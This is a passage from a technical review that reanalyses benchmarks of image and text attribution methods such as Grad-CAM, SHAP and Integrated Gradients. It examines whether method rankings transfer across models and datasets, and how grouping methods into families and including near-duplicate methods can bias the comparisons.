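ROAD, the deletion test that fills in pixels from their surroundings, did not produce consistent rankings. Duan and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-18 for satellite images and an Inception-v4 for food, in both deletion orders, and found no strong correlations among the four rankings. Four of the six comparisons change both the model and the dataset, so their correlations should be lower than if only one changed. But the other two compare the deletion orders on a single network, where ROAD was designed to improve agreement.

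Klein and colleagues are more optimistic. They conclude that rankings "typically generalize well" over datasets and architectures within one type of input, except for the CAM methods and LRP, but not from images to volumes or point clouds. For datasets, they base this on the finding that each method's rank, averaged over metrics, changes little between datasets. However, when metrics disagree, the methods' average ranks are close together anyway. If 11 metrics ranked 17 methods at random, each method's average would still be about 9, give or take 1.5, so two datasets would look similar even if their rankings were unrelated.

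Correlations avoid this problem, and one can compute them from Klein and colleagues' published average ranks. All values below are for faithfulness.

| Comparison | Methods | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and satellite images | 17 | 0.64 |
| Satellite images and retina scans | 17 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet and retina scans | 17 | 0.46 |
| CNNs and transformers, images | 14 | 0.72 |
| The same, without CAM methods and LRP | 10 | 0.84 |
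| Images and volumes | 17 | 0.60 |
| Images and point clouds | 14 | −0.06 |

None of the three correlations between image datasets would count as strong by Duan and colleagues' standard. Much of the conflict between the two benchmarks is therefore about what to call a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6.

The drop across input types is real for point clouds, where the ranking is unrelated to the one for images. LIME, for example, goes from last place to first. The ranking for volumes, however, resembles the image ranking about as much as the rankings for two image datasets resemble each other. Something is also wrong with the volume results, because three of the 11 faithfulness metrics put all 17 methods in exactly the same order, which is nearly the order in which the paper lists them. Most likely, the scores were tied or undefined and the software defaulted to the listed order. Leaving those metrics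 out barely changes the correlation between the volume and image rankings, which is then 0.61.

### Where the 0.35 comes from

Nishankar and colleagues correlated the method rankings for every pair of their eight backbones. The average correlation was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48, compared with 0.00 ± 0.06 for shuffled rankings. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. Recalculating from the published Pointing Game scores gives both figures and shows which methods and backbones account for the disagreement.

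| Methods | Backbone pairs | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 | All 28 | 0.35 |
| All 11 | The 15 pairs without an EfficientViT | 0.63 |
| All 11 | The 12 pairs of an EfficientViT with another design | −0.02 |
| Nine, without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ | All 28 | 0.60 |

Two CAM methods and one backbone design account for most of the ranking's failure to transfer. Without the CAM methods, the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rises from 0.17 to 0.87. Dropping the methods that changed rank the most will always raise a correlation, so 0.60 is a biased estimate of how well the ranking of other methods transfers. But Klein and colleagues had singled out CAM methods as an exception two years earlier, using different models and metrics.

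The table also shows that the published interval is too narrow. Treating the 28 correlations as independent gives almost the same interval, but they aren't independent, because each backbone appears in seven of them. Leaving out one design moves the average to 0.63, far outside the interval.

Near-ties might also have contributed, since Pointing Game scores are close to their ceiling on ResNet-50. The top four methods score 0.97 or 0.98, so their order means little. On MobileViT-v2, nine of the 11 methods score between 0.88 and 0.92. For six of the methods, Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of the map inside the object's exact outline, which has no such ceiling. The mean correlation for those six is 0.28 when they are ranked by the Pointing Game and 0.37 when they are ranked by the outline measure. Near-ties therefore lower the correlation somewhat, but they don't explain why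 it is low.

The choice of metric matters more. The mean correlation for each metric follows from the Friedman statistic χ², with k methods and N backbones:

mean ρ = [χ²/(k − 1) − 1] / (N − 1)

For the Pointing Game this gives (34.6/10 − 1)/7 = 0.35, as it should.

| Metric | Mean correlation between backbones |
|---|---|
| Sparseness | 0.74 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 0.38 |
| Pointing Game | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.18 |
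| Faithfulness correlation | −0.02 |

The sparseness ranking transfers best but is the least informative about quality. A map's concentration depends largely on the method's formula and the parts it scores, and neither changes much with the backbone. Noise in the scores may explain why the faithfulness correlation ranking transfers poorly.

Klein and colleagues found higher correlations partly because they averaged over many metrics, which removes some of this noise. Averaging can also hide real changes, because a method that rises under one metric and falls under another can keep the same average. Someone who relies on only one of those metrics would still see the method's rank change.

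For robustness in LATEC, the correlation between CNNs and transformers is 0.35 across all 14 shared methods and 0.90 without the CAM methods and LRP. However, Klein and colleagues adapted the CAM formula for transformers and used a different LRP propagation rule there, because the rules they used for CNNs did not work. They say that both versions bias the result and recommend LRP Attention for transformers instead. Some of the poor transfer may therefore come from comparing different formulas under the same name.

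### Grad-CAM and linear attention

Grad-CAM's peak falls inside the object's box for 98% of images on ResNet-50, 70% on EfficientViT-B1 and 55% on EfficientViT-B2, which is below the chance level of 61%. On Swin-B, the figure was 100%. EfficientViT and Swin-B both have a 7 × 7 feature map of the kind that Grad-CAM needs, and they differ mainly in their attention.

In ordinary attention, the output at position i is a weighted average of the values v from all positions:

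outᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) × vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ)

The network computes the vectors q and k from the features, and the exponential lets a position concentrate on a few others. Linear attention replaces exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) with a product φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ), where φ is a simple function such as ReLU. The network can then compute the sums over j once and reuse them at every position, which saves much computation. But every position now uses the same sums, and it is harder for a position to concentrate on a few others.

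Nishankar and colleagues argue that this spreads the features too evenly for Grad-CAM. Over 20 images, they measured how much the strength of the final features varied between positions, relative to the average, and found 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin-B. Grad-CAM adds and subtracts feature maps, and when they are all nearly flat, the result may be small values on either side of zero. Setting the negative values to zero and rescaling would then turn the largest value into a strong peak, wherever it was. This would be consistent with Grad-CAM's maps, which are concentrated but in the wrong place.

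The explanation is plausible but incomplete. ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S also let distant positions exchange information, but Grad-CAM scored 0.93 and 1.00 on them, respectively. Measuring how flat their features are would be a good test of the explanation. The two EfficientViT models also have fewer parameters than several of the other backbones, and the benchmark doesn't separate the effects of size and design.

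The other methods suggest that EfficientViT does not rely on the background, even though Grad-CAM highlights it. On EfficientViT-B2, SmoothGrad and VarGrad both score 0.92. Occlusion scores 0.88 on EfficientViT-B2 and 0.96 on EfficientViT-B1, so hiding the object usually changes the prediction more than hiding other regions, which means the model uses the object. Grad-CAM may still correctly identify which cells of the last feature map matter, but a cell doesn't necessarily represent the pixels underneath it, because attention has already moved the information elsewhere.

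### Grad-CAM++ and a denominator near zero

Grad-CAM++ has a separate problem on ViT-B/16, where it scores 0.49 and Grad-CAM scores 0.93. The two methods use the same features and gradients and differ only in how they weight the feature maps. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions, so positive and negative fluctuations cancel. Grad-CAM++ multiplies each positive gradient by cₖ(p) = D₂ / (2D₂ + Tₖ × D₃), where D₂ and D₃ are higher derivatives and Tₖ is the sum of feature map k. This factor becomes very large if the denominator is close to zero.

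Nishankar and colleagues attribute the near-zero denominators to global attention. In ViT-B/16, every patch affects the class score through the same attention step, so the derivatives combine many terms with different signs, which can cancel. Swin-B computes attention within small windows, so fewer terms interact.

The danger is easier to see in the form that common software uses. If the class score were simply a weighted sum of the features, D₂ and D₃ would both be zero and the formula would give 0/0. The original derivation of Grad-CAM++ therefore takes the exponential of the score first. With g for the slope of the score itself, and ignoring curvature, D₂ is then proportional to g² and D₃ to g³, so

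cₖ(p) = 1 / (2 + Tₖ × g)

Only positive slopes count, so the denominator can reach zero only if Tₖ is negative. Tₖ can't be negative in ResNet-50, because the last features have passed through ReLU, but features in a transformer can have either sign. If Tₖ = −10, a slope of 0.19 gives a denominator of 0.1 and contributes 0.19/0.1 = 1.9 to the map's weight, while a slope of 0.21 gives a denominator of −0.1 and contributes −2.1. A barely visible change to the image can therefore reverse the sign of a large weight.

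Swin-B's features can also be negative, but the network averages them over 49 positions before its last layer. Each slope is therefore only 1/49 of that layer's weight, which probably keeps Tₖ × g well away from −2. ViT-B/16 computes its output from the classification token, and the slope can be much larger for a few patches than for the rest. This unevenness may matter more than the number of interacting terms.

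The robustness scores fit either account. Max-Sensitivity on ViT-B/16 is 17.2 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.9 for Grad-CAM, while on Swin-B the two are almost equal, at 0.206 and 0.204. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images with their own code, the median for Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 was 2.0 and the worst image scored 523. On MaxViT-S, 78 of the 100 Grad-CAM++ maps were constant. This is hard to reconcile with a Pointing Game score of 0.80 on the same backbone unless the two implementations behave differently. Under either account, the failure is in Grad-CAM++ rather than in what the model uses, since Grad-CAM locates the object from the same features.

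### More datasets, and text

Gevaert and colleagues compared methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each, and concluded that results on one dataset do not necessarily carry over to another. Their cleanest example uses the same small CNN design on two sets of 28 × 28 greyscale images. On handwritten digits (MNIST), most methods clearly beat a random map on nearly all metrics. On pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), the CAM methods, Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution, SmoothGrad and VarGrad did much worse than the others. The two classifiers had different trained weights, so the clothing classifier may have relied on a kind of evidence that those methods capture badly.

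The three datasets of large photographs, all tested with a ResNet-18, produced more similar results. This agrees with the moderate correlations in LATEC and suggests that rankings transfer best between similar settings. Comparisons across image sizes are less conclusive because the network also changed.

Gevaert and colleagues also measured how consistently each metric ranked the methods across images, using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Most metrics were most consistent on the two datasets of small greyscale images. Rankings are noisier on larger images, so rankings from two datasets of photographs may correlate less than rankings from two datasets of digits, even if the methods behave equally regularly in both cases.

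In *M4* (2023), Li, Du and colleagues tested whether rankings hold within a single family of models. They standardised five faithfulness metrics within each model and added them up. Grad-CAM came first on ResNet-50, while Integrated Gradients came first on ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which are deeper versions of the same design. However, the ResNet-50 scores make this only weak evidence that rankings fail to transfer.

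| Metric on ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first (higher is better here) | 0.628 | 0.709 | 0.701 |
| Gap between the two deletion curves | 0.424 | 0.377 | 0.369 |
| Similarity to the average map over many models | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.820 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 2.496 | 2.373 | 2.323 |
| Match with a planted patch | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

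All three methods score almost perfectly on the last metric. Standardising makes their 0.002 difference as large as the differences on the other metrics, which gives Grad-CAM 1.2 points, its entire score. Without that metric, SmoothGrad would come first. Standardising can therefore change the ranking even if the methods and models have not changed.

The text results are more consistent. Li and colleagues used five language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. SmoothGrad came last on all five, usually by a wide margin, but three different methods came first, depending on the model. Li and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad does poorly because it adds noise to the numerical representations of words, and the right amount is hard to set. If so, better settings might improve its results. On image transformers, SmoothGrad beat Integrated Gradients in three cases out of four.

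### When scores move but the order doesn't

A change of model can raise or lower all the scores without reordering the methods. Daroya, Sun and Maji, in *COSE* (2023), compared seven methods on five datasets and eight models: two CNN and two transformer designs, each with two kinds of pretraining. Their metric combines two quantities. Consistency is the average similarity between a map and the map for an altered image with the same predicted class, after undoing any flip or rotation. Sensitivity is the average dissimilarity when the predicted class changes, either because the image has changed or because the map comes from an earlier stage of training. The final score is

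COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

A method with a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.2 scores only 0.33, so a map that never changes can't do well.

Every method scored higher on average with transformers than with CNNs, and Grad-CAM had the highest score in most of the experiments. Daroya and colleagues suggest that transformers are easier to explain because each patch has access to the whole image. The metric can't confirm this, because the higher scores could mean either that the methods work better on transformers or that the evidence transformers use changes more when their prediction does, in which case the maps should change more too.

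This doesn't contradict the instability of Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16. COSE uses a similarity score with an upper limit, so one very unstable map can't dominate the average as it can with Max-Sensitivity. COSE also compares maps under ordinary image changes, such as flips and brightness shifts.

### When the models really differ

Two models can make the same predictions for different reasons, which is easier to see in tabular data than in images. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and one linear model on 24 datasets. For test cases where all five predicted the same class, the study measured how SHAP's feature rankings correlated across models. It therefore compares one method's attributions for different models, not the ranking of several methods.

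The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the linear one. To predict income in a census dataset, XGBoost (a tree model) relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied mainly on education, sex and age. Of 200 people for whom the two models made the same prediction, 99.5% had at least one difference in the top three features.

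There is a good reason for both attributions to be correct. For a linear model with weight wⱼ on feature j, the Shapley value is

φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of feature j)

so the score for education can't depend on a person's experience. A tree model can learn that education matters more for experienced workers, and its attribution for education then changes with experience. The models compute different functions that happen to fall on the same side of the decision boundary for these people.

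Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the class of model. The main evidence is an experiment on identical training data, where two XGBoost models with different random seeds agreed perfectly (1.000), while XGBoost and logistic regression correlated at only 0.37. But XGBoost uses no random sampling by default, so changing the seed should have no effect, and the control probably compared two identical models. Different tree algorithms correlated at 0.59 to 0.73. Neural networks correlated at 0.55 with one another, only slightly above their 0.51 with trees or linear models.

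Some of the gap may also come from the attribution software. The study used TreeSHAP for the tree models and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, and the two can fill in absent features differently. LIME treats both kinds of model the same way, and using it shrank the gap from 0.26 to 0.08 on the five datasets tested. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximation, which makes every model look more linear than it is. Running Kernel SHAP on all five models with the same rule for absent features would show which explanation is right.

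Even if the models differ this much, the ranking of methods may stay the same. A faithful method should give the tree model and the linear model different attributions and score high on faithfulness for both. A ranking by localization is more likely to change, because a faithful method scores lower on any model that relies on the background. On such a model, a method that always marks the centre of the photograph may score higher than the faithful one.

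## How grouping methods can bias the result

Rankings of single methods often change from one model to the next, so conclusions about whole families, such as "CAM methods localize best", can be appealing. Grouping also reduces the number of comparisons. The 13 methods that Nishankar and colleagues tested form 78 pairs, but their four families form only six. A reader can use a family's results to guess how an untested member would do, and a practitioner can use families to pick a varied set of methods. Klein and colleagues, for example, recommend combining methods that score single pixels with methods that mark whole regions, partly because the two kinds perform differently in evaluations.

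All of this depends on methods in the same family being more alike than methods in different families. On the Pointing Game, the 11 methods that run on all eight backbones have average scores between 0.71 and 0.88. Sorting them into gradient, CAM and perturbation families explains 13% of the variance in these averages. Random groups of the same sizes would explain 20% on average, so a method's family doesn't help predict its score on this metric. Families can be more informative elsewhere. For example, LIME and Kernel SHAP, the two linear surrogates in LATEC, rank in the bottom two of 17 methods for faithfulness on images.

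### An average that describes no member

On ViT-B/16, the CAM family and the gradient family both average 0.71 on the Pointing Game. But the CAM average combines Grad-CAM at 0.93 and Grad-CAM++ at 0.49, the best and worst scores of all 13 methods on that backbone. Grad-CAM therefore localizes better than every gradient method and Grad-CAM++ localizes worse, even though the family averages are equal.

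The SHAP methods in LATEC differ just as much. Their mean faithfulness ranks on images are 4.8, 5.9 and 14.3, which average 8.3, but every method ranks more than two places away from that average.

Running times have the same problem. The six gradient methods take 105 milliseconds per map on average, but five of them take 21 to 40 milliseconds and Integrated Gradients takes 480. The perturbation methods average 4.4 seconds, but RISE takes 0.7 seconds, LIME 1.5 and Occlusion 11.0. Integrated Gradients is therefore closer in running time to RISE than to any other gradient method.

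The remedy is to print each method's score next to its family average, which adds only a few rows to a table. The individual scores don't help much in predicting how an untested method would do. Because there are only two CAM scores and they are far apart (0.93 and 0.49), a 95% prediction interval for a third CAM method would cover every possible score from 0 to 1.

### Moving one method changes the verdict

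GradientSHAP is the clearest example of a method that papers assign to different families. *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026) gives it yet another label, game-theoretic. The table shows how much such choices affect LATEC's faithfulness ranks on images, where lower is better. The gradient family starts with the plain gradient, Input × Gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients.

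| Assignment | Gradient family | SHAP family |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients and Kernel SHAP both count as SHAP | 8.25 | 8.33 |
| Expected Gradients moves to the gradient family | 7.78 | 9.55 |
| Kernel SHAP moves to the linear surrogates | 8.25 | 5.36 |
| Both move | 7.78 | 4.82 |

The SHAP family ranks level with the gradient family, well behind it or well ahead of it, depending on which family each of two methods is assigned to. All four assignments are defensible, and none of them changes the rank of any individual method.

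A little algebra shows when a move is dangerous. If a family has n members with an average of m, removing a member with score x changes the average by

(m − x) / (n − 1)

Grouping methods risks biasing the result when a family is small and has an unusual member. Removing Expected Gradients from the SHAP family would change the family's average rank by (8.33 − 5.91)/2 = 1.21 places. In the August 2026 benchmark, the same method, there called GradientSHAP, averages 0.785 on the Pointing Game, and its family of six gradient methods averages 0.782. Removing it would change that family's average by less than 0.001.

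Researchers can guard against this bias by repeating the analysis under every grouping that has some basis in the literature, and claiming a difference between families only if it holds under all of them. In LATEC, the difference between gradient and SHAP methods would not hold. This check can't identify the right grouping, and a sufficiently strange one could overturn almost any result, so each grouping needs a justification that doesn't refer to the scores.

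### Near-copies in the pool

Grouping can also affect the rankings of single methods, because including many members of one family can worsen the mean ranks of methods outside it. For example, if method A beats method B in three of five settings, their mean ranks are 1.4 and 1.6, so A leads. If the pool also includes three near-copies of B that always finish just behind it, A still ranks first when it beats B but ranks fifth instead of second when it loses. A's mean rank worsens to 2.6, while B's stays at 1.6.

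The log-odds scores that Duan and colleagues use for their leaderboard don't prevent this. With half a win added to each side, A's log-odds are ln(3.5/2.5) = 0.34 against B and against each copy, and B's are ln(5.5/0.5) = 2.40 against each copy. With the copies present, B's score is therefore (−0.34 + 3 × 2.40)/5 = 1.37.

| Method | Mean rank, A and B only | Mean rank, with copies | Log-odds score, A and B only | Log-odds score, with copies |
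|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.17 | 1.37 |
| Copy 1 | | 2.6 | | 0.41 |
| Copy 2 | | 3.6 | | −0.55 |
| Copy 3 | | 4.6 | | −1.51 |

Under log-odds, A drops to third place, behind a copy of B that it beats in three of five settings. B gains so much because its easy wins over its own copies count as much as wins over real competitors.

The direction of the bias depends on how good the copies are. If each copy finished ahead of B half the time, B's mean rank would be 3.1 and A would keep its lead at 2.6. The bias is dangerous when the pool includes a method and slightly weaker versions of it, which is common when researchers propose a new method and include its variants.

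In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, a paper about comparing classifiers, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) object to the Nemenyi test and similar tests because the mean ranks of two methods depend on every other method in the comparison.

In one example, two classifiers each win on 10 of 20 datasets by the same margin. Comparing them directly gives a p-value of 1, the strongest possible result in favour of no difference. When three more classifiers are added to the comparison, the same two have mean ranks of 2 and 3.5. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so the difference counts as significant.

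Adding classifiers to the pool can also hide a real difference. In another example, one classifier is better than another, and a sign test on 20 datasets would detect this 94% of the time. After three much stronger classifiers are added, the mean-rank test detects it less than 5% of the time. The gap between the two classifiers stays the same, but the critical difference grows with the size of the pool.

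Benavoli and colleagues also found the effect in real results for seven classifiers on 54 datasets. They compared naive Bayes with an extension called hidden naive Bayes in each of the ten possible pools of four classifiers that contain both. The difference between the two was significant under the test in seven of the ten pools.

LATEC contains a similar case. Grad-CAM beats Integrated Gradients under six of the 11 faithfulness metrics on images, but Integrated Gradients has the better mean rank, 7.5 against 8.0. The ranked methods also include Input × Gradient, DeepLIFT and LRP. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that, under certain conditions, the standard versions of these three are exactly or approximately equivalent to Integrated Gradients or to one another. If we remove the three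 and rank the rest again, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients tie at a mean rank of 6.64. If we also remove the two methods related to Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients leads by only 0.09.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair of methods separately with a sign test or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, so that the result doesn't depend on which other methods are in the pool. But this needs more models than most benchmarks have. With eight backbones, the smallest p-value either test can give is 2/2⁸ = 0.0078. Comparing 11 methods means testing 55 pairs, so a simple correction requires a p-value below 0.05/55 = 0.0009. No pair could pass, even if one method won on every backbone. At least 12 backbones would be necessary.

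Keeping only one method from each set of near-copies is simpler, but the choice of method can affect the result. Gevaert and colleagues found that DeepLIFT SHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet images under most metrics, but DeepLIFT did better on a majority of handwritten digit images under almost all metrics.

The ranking could also combine the settings differently. Ordering methods by mean rank is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Xu and colleagues also discuss the Schulze and Kemeny–Young rules, which put a candidate first if it beats every other candidate head to head. A does this in the constructed example, so both rules would keep it first. But they don't account for how convincing each win is, and A's three wins out of five could easily be luck.

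Near-copies also matter when researchers combine maps. Xu and colleagues combined ten attribution methods, eight of which pass a signal backward through the network, so a plain average gives that group 80% of the weight. On one ImageNet masking test, where lower is better, the plain average scored 0.37, the best single method scored 0.34, and a Borda count over a filtered set of maps scored 0.31. To check whether dependence between the maps was a problem, they trained separate models on separate parts of the data and found no meaningful difference. The methods were still related, however, so the effect of including eight similar ones remains untested.

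### Families that are missing from some models

Both attention methods in Nishankar and colleagues' study run on only one of the eight backbones, ViT-B/16. Averaging each family's results over the backbones it runs on therefore compares attention methods on one model with the other families on eight.

| Family | Pointing Game, ViT-B/16 only | Pointing Game, all available backbones |
|---|---|---|
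| Perturbation | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Attention | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| CAM | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Attention ranks second on the shared backbone and last in the overall averages, although its score is the same in both columns. Its rank changes because the shared backbone, ViT-B/16, is a hard one for this metric. The 11 methods that run on all eight backbones average 0.73 on ViT-B/16 and 0.80 overall.

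One could correct for this by assuming that every family's score drops by the same amount on a hard backbone. Attention scores 0.006 above the average of the 11 other methods on ViT-B/16, so its corrected score would be about 0.81, between CAM and gradient. But this would estimate a score for methods that nobody can run on most of those models. The software for AttnLRP, the LRP variant for transformers, can fall back on generic rules for other backbones, but Nishankar and colleagues left those cells empty because a poor score could then come from using the wrong algorithm. They count the missing results as a finding, since most recent transformers have no attention method with properly defined rules.

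LATEC ranks 17 methods on images but only 14 on point clouds, where the CAM methods are missing, so average ranks can't be compared directly between the two. The three attention methods have an average faithfulness rank of 8.58 on images, slightly better than the middle rank of 9. Their average on point clouds is almost the same, 8.55, but that is about one place worse than the middle rank of 7.5.

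Dividing ranks by the length of the list would make these numbers easier to compare, but it would ignore which methods are missing. Ranking the same methods in both cases is better. Without the CAM methods, attention has an average rank of 7.33 on images and ranks 1.2 places worse on point clouds.

The safest way to compare families is to use only shared methods and models, but this can discard most of the data. In the August 2026 benchmark, a fair comparison of all four families uses one of the eight backbones and includes only two attention methods. For the same reason, the benchmark's Friedman results cover only three of the four families.

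### Groups chosen after seeing the results

Seventeen methods form 136 pairs and can be split into two groups in 65,535 ways. Anyone who looks at the scores before choosing a split can find one with a large difference between the groups, and can usually describe the split with a plausible label.

In LATEC, the two best methods for faithfulness on images are DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients. Their average rank is 5.4, compared with 9.5 for the other 15 methods. Both average over several reference inputs, so someone who picked these two for their scores could easily present them as a "multi-reference family" that beats all other methods by four places.

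Some of that gap would appear even if the methods were equally good. If 11 metrics ranked 17 methods at random, the best two would have an average rank of about 6.6 and the rest about 9.3, a gap of 2.7 places. The observed gap is larger, so the pair may have a real advantage, but the gap should be compared with 2.7 rather than zero. Under random ranking, a pair named before seeing the scores would have a 1 in 136 chance of being the top two, while a pair chosen afterwards for having the best scores is certain to be.

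Fresh data gives a better test. On volumes, the same two methods have an average rank of 6.6 out of 17, excluding the three metrics with suspiciously identical rankings. A pair fixed in advance would average 9 by chance, so this result supports the idea that using several references helps. On point clouds, their average rank is 8.1 out of 14, slightly worse than the 7.5 expected by chance. The advantage may be real for images and volumes, but it isn't a general property of methods with several references.

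Researchers should fix the groups before they compute any scores, and publish the list. If they find a promising group afterwards, they should label it as exploratory and test it on other datasets. Groups fixed in advance can still be biased, since most researchers already know how the well-known methods did in earlier studies. Fixing them can also commit researchers to a bad grouping. For example, grouping Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT SHAP and Kernel SHAP together would have followed common practice but produced a misleading average.

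### Grouping by measured behaviour

Researchers can also group methods by how they behave instead of by name or formula. Klein and colleagues correlated the methods' ranks across metrics, datasets and models. A high correlation means that two methods tend to rank well or badly in the same settings. They found positive correlations within the CAM, attention and linear surrogate groups, but none within the SHAP group. Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient and DeepLIFT were very strongly correlated with one another.

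The published image ranks under all 20 metrics give the same picture.

| Group | Correlations between members |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient, DeepLIFT | 0.70 to 0.84 |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | 0.69 |
| Attention methods | 0.38 to 0.76 |
| CAM methods | 0.22 to 0.48 |
| SHAP methods | −0.17 to 0.08 |

The correlations are weakest in the families with the most familiar names. The correlation between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients is −0.52, which supports the advice to combine region methods with pixel methods.

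To turn correlations into groups, researchers can use hierarchical clustering. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes a procedure for a different kind of attribution method, which traces a language model's output back to its training examples, but the steps are general:

1. Convert each similarity y into a distance, d = 1 − y.
2. Merge the two closest methods into a group.
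3. Define the distance between two groups as the average distance between their members.
4. Keep merging the closest groups until only one is left.

We can try this on LATEC's three SHAP methods and the method closest to each among the other 14, using the correlations on images.

| Merge | Distance |
|---|---|
| Expected Gradients with attention rollout | 0.28 |
| Kernel SHAP with LIME | 0.31 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP with DeepLIFT | 0.48 |
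| The Kernel SHAP pair with the DeepLIFT SHAP pair | 1.07 |
| All six methods | 1.33 |

Each SHAP method merges with a different non-SHAP method at a much smaller distance than with another SHAP method. The three resulting pairs merge with each other only at distances above 1, where the average correlation is negative, so combining them is not justified.

Two of the pairs make sense because the methods in each share most of their computation, but pairing Expected Gradients with attention rollout doesn't, since rollout's maps don't depend on the class. These two methods have similar ranks largely because both produce spread-out maps, which score badly on LATEC's complexity metrics and well on relative stability. Methods with similar ranks therefore don't necessarily produce similar maps. Two methods can also both rank low because they both fail, even if they mark completely different pixels.

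The 2026 paper also gives a way to test whether the groups are stable. The cophenetic distance between two methods is the distance at which they first end up in the same group. The test correlates these distances, across all pairs of methods, between two clusterings. A correlation near 1 means that the same methods join early in both.

Repeating the clustering of the six methods on LATEC's point clouds gives a cophenetic correlation of only about 0.1 with the image clustering. On point clouds, LIME joins DeepLIFT first, and Expected Gradients joins DeepLIFT SHAP. The estimate is rough because it rests on six methods and 20 metrics, some of them near-duplicates, but it does not support applying groups found on one type of input to another.

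Gevaert and colleagues also found a split within the SHAP family on five of their eight datasets. Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP did well on some metrics, while DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients did well on others. They suggest that the split comes from the size of the parts being scored, because Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP both produce coarse maps. In their study Kernel SHAP behaved like a successful region method, but in LATEC, which used only ten masked images per map, it behaved like LIME and ranked near the bottom. Which methods group together in the results can therefore depend on their settings as well as their formulas.

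### Comparing the maps themselves

Comparing maps directly avoids grouping methods that rank similarly for different reasons. In the image comparison by Krishna and colleagues, the most important segments for LIME and Kernel SHAP overlapped by 95%, while the other pairs of gradient methods disagreed about as much as Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. By this standard, the linear surrogates form a group but the gradient methods do not, though some of the contrast arises because the surrogates were compared by segment and the gradient methods by pixel.

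*Challenging the Black Box* (2024) compared maps for a network that identifies types of wood, using 270 samples with features marked by wood anatomists. Averaged over the samples, agreement between most methods was only weak by two similarity measures. The paper distinguishes methods that read the network's last feature maps from those that work back to the pixels. This difference in layer may matter more than the family a method is grouped under.

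Groups based on maps don't always carry over between text studies either. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) measured how often methods picked the same words as most important. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed most, and every pair that included Integrated Gradients or Input × Gradient was in the lowest-agreement group. Krishna and colleagues had earlier found the opposite in their text results, where gradient methods agreed more than perturbation methods.

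Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient are also among the most similar methods in LATEC when we compare their ranks. The data and models differ, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but it is a good reason to measure both kinds of similarity on the same maps. LATEC's released maps would make this possible for images, volumes and point clouds. In the text study, agreement rose for most pairs of methods as the number of top words increased, so researchers should try several cutoffs before grouping methods.

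### Weighting families and testing them

If a benchmark contains six gradient methods and two CAM methods, a plain average over methods gives the gradient family three times as much weight as the CAM family. This can change conclusions about models as well as methods, such as which backbone is easier to explain, judged by the average Pointing Game score.

| Backbone | Every method counts equally | Every family counts equally |
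|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The answer reverses because CAM methods do very well on Swin-B and very badly on EfficientViT-B1, and weighting families equally raises their share of the total weight from 18% to 33%. Both columns are valid. Equal method weights suit someone picking one of these 11 methods at random, though nobody chooses a method that way. For a general claim about different approaches, it makes sense to weight the families equally.

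Giving each family equal weight also corrects the constructed ranking. If B and its three copies each count as a quarter of a competitor, losing to all four lowers A by only one place, and its mean rank returns to 1.4. Log-odds scores must also exclude comparisons within a family, because otherwise B still gains from beating its copies. However, weighting gives each method in a small family a lot of influence. Each CAM method counts three times as much as each gradient method, so one software fault in Grad-CAM++ could decide the result. The weights also depend on the grouping, so all the disputes about which methods belong to which family still apply.

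A statistical model can handle these problems more carefully by treating methods as nested in families, which means that each method belongs to exactly one family and has its own deviation from the family's average:

score = overall average + family effect + method's deviation + backbone effect + family × backbone effect + noise

For a claim about families of methods, the relevant variation is between methods in the same family. Perturbation methods scored 0.044 higher than gradient methods on the Pointing Game, averaged over the eight backbones. The variation within families, estimated from all three, gives this difference a standard error of about 0.045, so chance could easily produce a difference this large. Treating every image, method and backbone as an independent observation gives a standard error of only about 0.003, which makes the same difference look overwhelming, at 14 standard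 errors.

Adding images can't fix this, and adding backbones helps only a little, because the comparison still has just six gradient methods and three perturbation methods. Fixing it requires adding distinct methods to each family, since near-copies would make a family look more uniform than it is.

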